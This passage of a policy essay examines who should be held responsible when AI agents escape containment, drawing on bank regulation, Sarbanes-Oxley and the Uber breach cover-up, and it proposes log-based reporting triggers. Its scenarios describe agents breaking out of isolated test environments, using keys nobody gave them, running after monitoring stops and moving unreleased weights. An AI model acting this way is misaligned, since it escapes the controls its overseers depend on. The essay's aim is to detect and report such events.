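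The mayor is the worst choice for outcome responsibility. A mayor has almost no say in how a company trains or tests its models, and a mayor whose city relies on the company for jobs and tax revenue has a reason to hide the company's incidents. A government could limit the mayor's duty to passing on warnings and assign inspections to an authority that the city neither funds nor promotes.

### Naming bankers in advance

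Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to say in advance who is responsible for what. Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the financial crisis, when confidence in financial regulation was low. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager, and each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. The firm must also certify every year that less senior staff whose work could seriously harm it or its customers are fit for their jobs.

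The regulators can punish a manager for something that goes wrong in the manager's area only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. The regime therefore mainly creates conduct responsibility.

The statements help regulators find the right person. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, later fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* notes that the findings relied on Abarca's statement, which identified him as the owner of the risk. Another senior manager shared some of the same responsibilities but is not mentioned in the findings. A manager who notices this has a reason to keep their own statement short and vague.

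Regulators have punished few people. In the first six years they took enforcement action against only one person, although the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, had opened 53 investigations (*Rumblings over UK review of 'bad apples' regime*). That person was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, whom they fined £642,430 (GRIP, *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*) in 2018 for mishandling a whistleblower's complaint. Abarca was the second. The third was Iain Hunter of Wyelands Bank (A&O Shearman, *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*), whom they fined £119,000 (Linklaters, *New SMCR fine*).

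Staley's second case was about honesty. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban from senior financial posts and a fine of about £1.1 million, because Staley had recklessly approved a letter that misled the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (SteelEye's *James "Jes" Staley Ban and Fine Upheld by Upper Tribunal* (2025)). The tribunal could compare the letter with the facts. It is harder to decide whether a manager took reasonable steps. Under the previous British regime, according to Citi, a tribunal decided that the regulator had not shown that a new chief executive named Pottage had responded unreasonably to weak controls.

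Three or four cases can't show whether the regime works. There may be so few because managers fear the regime and behave better, or because regulators avoid cases they expect to lose. HM Treasury's review relies largely on opinions, many from the firms the regime covers, which favour lighter rules. The firms complained about updating statements for temporary changes, such as covering for a colleague, and said that personal accountability puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans.

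The government intends to take the detailed rules on statements and certification out of the law and leave them to regulators. In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA expects this to save firms £229.9 million a year, but warned that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm (EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026)). Firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval, and lawyers told Law360 in *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that unsuitable people might get through.

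The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the changes as support for growth. So a national government can face a milder version of the mayor's conflict, here ten years after the rules took effect. An AI law would probably last longer if it named only a few people for the most important responsibilities, which are approving a hacking test with safeguards off, stopping it, reading the logs and sending the reports.

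### Signing for the accounts

After accounting frauds brought down Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

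The signature makes it harder to claim ignorance, but not impossible. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the act. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Many companies now have junior managers sign similar certificates for the managers above them. This can reveal problems, but it also gives the chief executive documents to cite when claiming ignorance.

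Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in a 2008 paper. Before the act passed in 2002, companies had increasingly inflated their profits through accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay. This fell after the act, but companies did more to inflate profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Auditors can challenge an estimate, but a company is free to cut its research budget, so the dishonesty seems to have moved to a form that requiring signatures could not prevent. The study can't isolate the effect of the signatures, because Congress also tightened audits and the scandals had made everyone more careful.

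An AI developer's chief executive could certify twice a year that the company had run the required safeguards and reported every listed incident. The certificate would be useful only if the safeguards and incidents were defined specifically enough for someone to prove it false.

### The security chief who hid a breach

Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, became a warning to people in similar jobs. Uber hired him in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating an earlier theft of drivers' data. Sullivan testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted its data. In October 2016 hackers broke in using much the same method as in the earlier theft and downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

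The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) describes what followed. Sullivan and some colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through a programme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. The hackers signed an agreement that presented the theft as research. Sullivan did not tell Uber's top lawyer, and he approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi arrived as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach. As a newcomer, he had played no part in the original decision, so he had no role of his own to protect.

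The hackers had meanwhile broken into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer of Uber Convicted of Federal Charges*. The jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation, which carries up to five years in prison, and of concealing a felony, which carries up to three. The judge gave him three years' probation (The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*) and a $50,000 fine. The appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2026 (MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026)).

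Sullivan argued that the jury should have been allowed to convict him only if it found that he personally had a duty to tell the FTC. The appeal judges did not decide whether he was right. Uber had admitted that it had a duty to disclose, and they saw no realistic way the jury could have convicted Sullivan without finding that he had caused Uber to break that duty. A law can therefore place the reporting duty on a company alone and still apply to the person who blocks the report.

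The same charges might fail after an AI incident. This kind of obstruction requires a pending federal proceeding, and Uber happened to be facing one. Concealing a felony requires someone to have committed one, and an AI agent acting on its own can't commit a crime.

Sullivan was prosecuted for hiding the breach rather than for the breach itself, but his conviction and similar cases still alarmed other security chiefs. ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating* covers a survey by the security firm BlackFog in which seven in ten respondents said such cases had worsened their opinion of the job. About a third saw a no-win situation, in which their employer would punish them for reporting failings and prosecutors would punish them for not reporting them. But CyberScoop reported from the same survey that nearly half thought personal liability would improve accountability and transparency.

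Some of their responses would improve reporting. Security chiefs told a writer for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that they might insist on processes that automatically notify certain board members of a breach, which would have made Sullivan's approach much harder. Less encouragingly, 27 percent of respondents in Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?* chose to let another department, such as legal or compliance, determine when a breach had officially occurred. If a law counts the reporting deadline from that determination, whoever makes it controls the deadline.

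The fear also has a basis outside the Uber case. In 2023 the SEC charged the security chief of the software company SolarWinds with fraud over what the company had told investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case, and the SEC later dropped the rest. Experienced security chiefs had warned the court that such charges could discourage their colleagues from trusting the government (IT Brew, *CISOs and former CISOs getting liability chills*, 2024). *Resisting Hindsight Bias* (2023), by the law firm Debevoise, proposes judging security chiefs by whether they made a good-faith effort. This protects honest people, but good faith is harder to check than whether someone ran a prescribed test.

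Sullivan also had a conflict of interest that better rules could have prevented. Disclosing the breach would have called his testimony about encryption into question, and he had a large say in whether Uber disclosed it. The person responsible for safeguards should not also control whether a failure is reported.

### Whether the company should answer alone

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, argues for moving away from personal fault altogether. In many countries, a company is liable only if someone within it did wrong. As AI systems act more independently, harm may result from hundreds of small decisions, none of them clearly wrong, and a court that requires individual fault would have to find the company not liable. Petrin would instead ask whether the company as a whole fell below a reasonable standard of care.

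Courts already work roughly this way. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and did not look for a careless employee. Petrin expects managers' personal fault to matter very little in the long run. Managers would be stewards who make sure the company has proper systems and controls, and if courts held them liable at all, it would be mainly for failing to do this.

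This argument is convincing for outcomes. If a thousand agents leave a badly sealed environment, blaming any one person for the whole event will be somewhat arbitrary. The argument is much weaker for reporting, because there the harm comes from someone who reads the log and decides not to pass it on, as Sullivan did. A fine on Uber would have cost Sullivan little, and he could have left before Uber paid it.

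Even Petrin's stewards would need personal duties, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a version of them. Directors and officers can be liable to the company if they "utterly" failed to set up controls or consciously ignored them, and courts have become more open to such claims when the risk is central to the business. Losing control of its agents is plausibly such a risk for a frontier developer. Directors also can't ignore clear warnings that reach them. That rule alone would reward boards for avoiding warnings, but having no system to collect them can also be a breach.

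Criminal law can likewise punish a company's conduct before anyone proves a particular harm. Slabe points out that Congress made it a federal crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, an offence that was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

A reasonable division of responsibility would make the company pay for harm and give named people a few specific duties. Companies can afford compensation that an employee can't, while a ban or a prison sentence for hiding an incident affects the person who chose to hide it. Personal duties also make it harder to recruit people, which is a reason to attach serious penalties only to acts an honest person can easily avoid.

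### What to count

Counting incidents is a poor way to judge a duty-holder because the count depends on how hard they look. Suppose agents escape 20 times a year at one developer and 10 times at another. If the first notices a fifth of its escapes and the second notices nine tenths, the first records four and the second records nine. Anthropic's count rose by three when it reviewed its old tests, although its models had not become more dangerous.

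Luck also matters when the numbers are small. Suppose both developers notice every escape, and a regulator allows three a year. If escapes happen independently, a careless developer that averages four a year will stay within the limit in 43 percent of years, and a careful one that averages two will exceed it in about one year in seven. A company can also lower its count by running fewer hacking tests, which would leave it knowing less about its own models.

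A limit also creates a cliff, where a tiny change in the reported number greatly changes the penalty. This is why Chinese provinces clustered just below their death ceilings. Suppose a fine jumps from one million to five million yuan at a million leaked records, and a company estimates that its agent leaked 1,020,000. Lowering the estimate by 2 percent would save the company four million yuan. If the fine instead rose by five yuan per record, the same change would save about 100,000 yuan and would hardly be worth the risk.

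Reporting rules need a threshold, because an event is either reportable or it isn't. But the threshold causes little trouble if crossing it has only minor consequences. For example, a regulator could put minor events on a monthly list with one line each and ask for a full report only when it wants to know more.

The best trigger for a report is something that happened, not an opinion about what it means. Under California's law, a model's deception is reportable only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so the developer has to judge its own danger first. A regulator could use events such as these instead:

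- a program in an isolated environment connects to an outside address
- an agent uses a password or key that nobody gave it
- monitoring stops while agents are still running
- a copy of unreleased model weights leaves approved storage.

Each of these events should leave a timestamped record. Two engineers reading the same log would nearly always agree on whether the event happened, and the reporting period could start at the logged time whatever lawyers conclude later.

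Such a list has weaknesses. A developer could avoid the first trigger by never declaring an environment isolated, so the regulator would also have to specify which tests require isolation. Harmless events, such as a misconfigured software update, would set off some of the triggers. Nobody can list every worrying event in advance, either. When OpenAI's agents began using their own message board, they may not have set off any of the four triggers if the board was inside the company's network. Companies would still need a way to report anything else that worries them, without being penalized for misjudging it.

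### An escape that harms nobody

Suppose an agent finds a gap in its test environment, connects to the internet, reads a few public web pages and stops. Nobody is hurt. The next morning, the company's head of testing sees the connection in the logs. If the company keeps quiet, the authority has a 10 percent chance of finding out.

The government could punish the head of testing for every incident, fine only the company, or split the duties and impose no penalty for the escape itself. In this invented example, the penalty for an incident is 100 under the first two rules. The penalty for hiding one is 300 if the authority finds out, and reporting always brings a burden of 10 in time and awkward questions.

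| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager punished per incident | 110 | 30 | Silence |
| Fine on the company only | 110 | 30 | Silence |
| Split duties, safeguards in order | 10 | 30 | Report |
| Split duties, a safeguard skipped | 70 | 36 | Silence |

If the government punishes the manager per incident, the head of testing will keep quiet or record the connection as a planned network check. To make reporting the better choice, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 1,100, which may be more than the manager has to lose. The rule does give the manager a strong reason to prevent escapes that outsiders would notice, such as an attack on another company. But the authority learns nothing about an escape like this one, and other developers with the same gap get no warning.

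If only the company can be fined, it faces the same calculation but can afford a much larger penalty. If the penalty for hiding an incident were 2,000, silence would cost the company 200 on average, and it would do better to report. But that penalty applies only if the company knew about the incident. If the authority discovers an escape that the company had missed, the company pays the ordinary 100, so ignorance costs it 10 on average. The head of testing pays nothing either way and may not want to delay a release that the team has worked on for months. The company and the head of testing are therefore both better off if the head of testing closes the log and says nothing, and better still if nobody opens it.

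Under split duties, the head of testing has conduct responsibility for safeguards. They must check the isolation before each hacking test and lose 60 for skipping the check, whether or not an agent escapes. The head of security has strict reporting responsibility and must get a report of any listed event to the authority within 72 hours of the log entry. The penalty for missing the deadline is the same even if the event looked harmless or nobody read the log. If the head of testing did the check, the head of security compares a loss of 10 from reporting with a loss of 30 from not reporting, and sends the report.

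If the head of testing skipped the check, the report will reveal it. The two managers together would then lose 70 by reporting, but only an expected 36 by staying silent (a 10 percent chance of losing 360). The head of security still does better by reporting, but the head of testing has good reason to offer a favour in return for silence. The authority can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the logs. If that raises the chance of discovery from 10 to 20 percent, the managers' expected loss from silence rises to 72, which is more than they would lose by reporting. The authority could also cut the penalty for a skipped check to 25 when it learns of the lapse only from a report, which would reduce their combined loss from reporting to 35.

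Strict reporting is also hard on an honest team that overlooks a log entry for a week. The authority can soften it by setting a penalty of, say, 15 for a late report that arrives before anyone else discovers the event. With the usual 10 for making the report, the total is 25, still less than the 30 for continued silence.

The main weakness of split duties is that they do less to prevent incidents. If the head of testing ran every required check and the agent escaped through a gap the checks didn't cover, nobody would face any consequences beyond those of the report. Until the authority added a check for the gap, any developer that knew about it could leave it open without breaking a rule.
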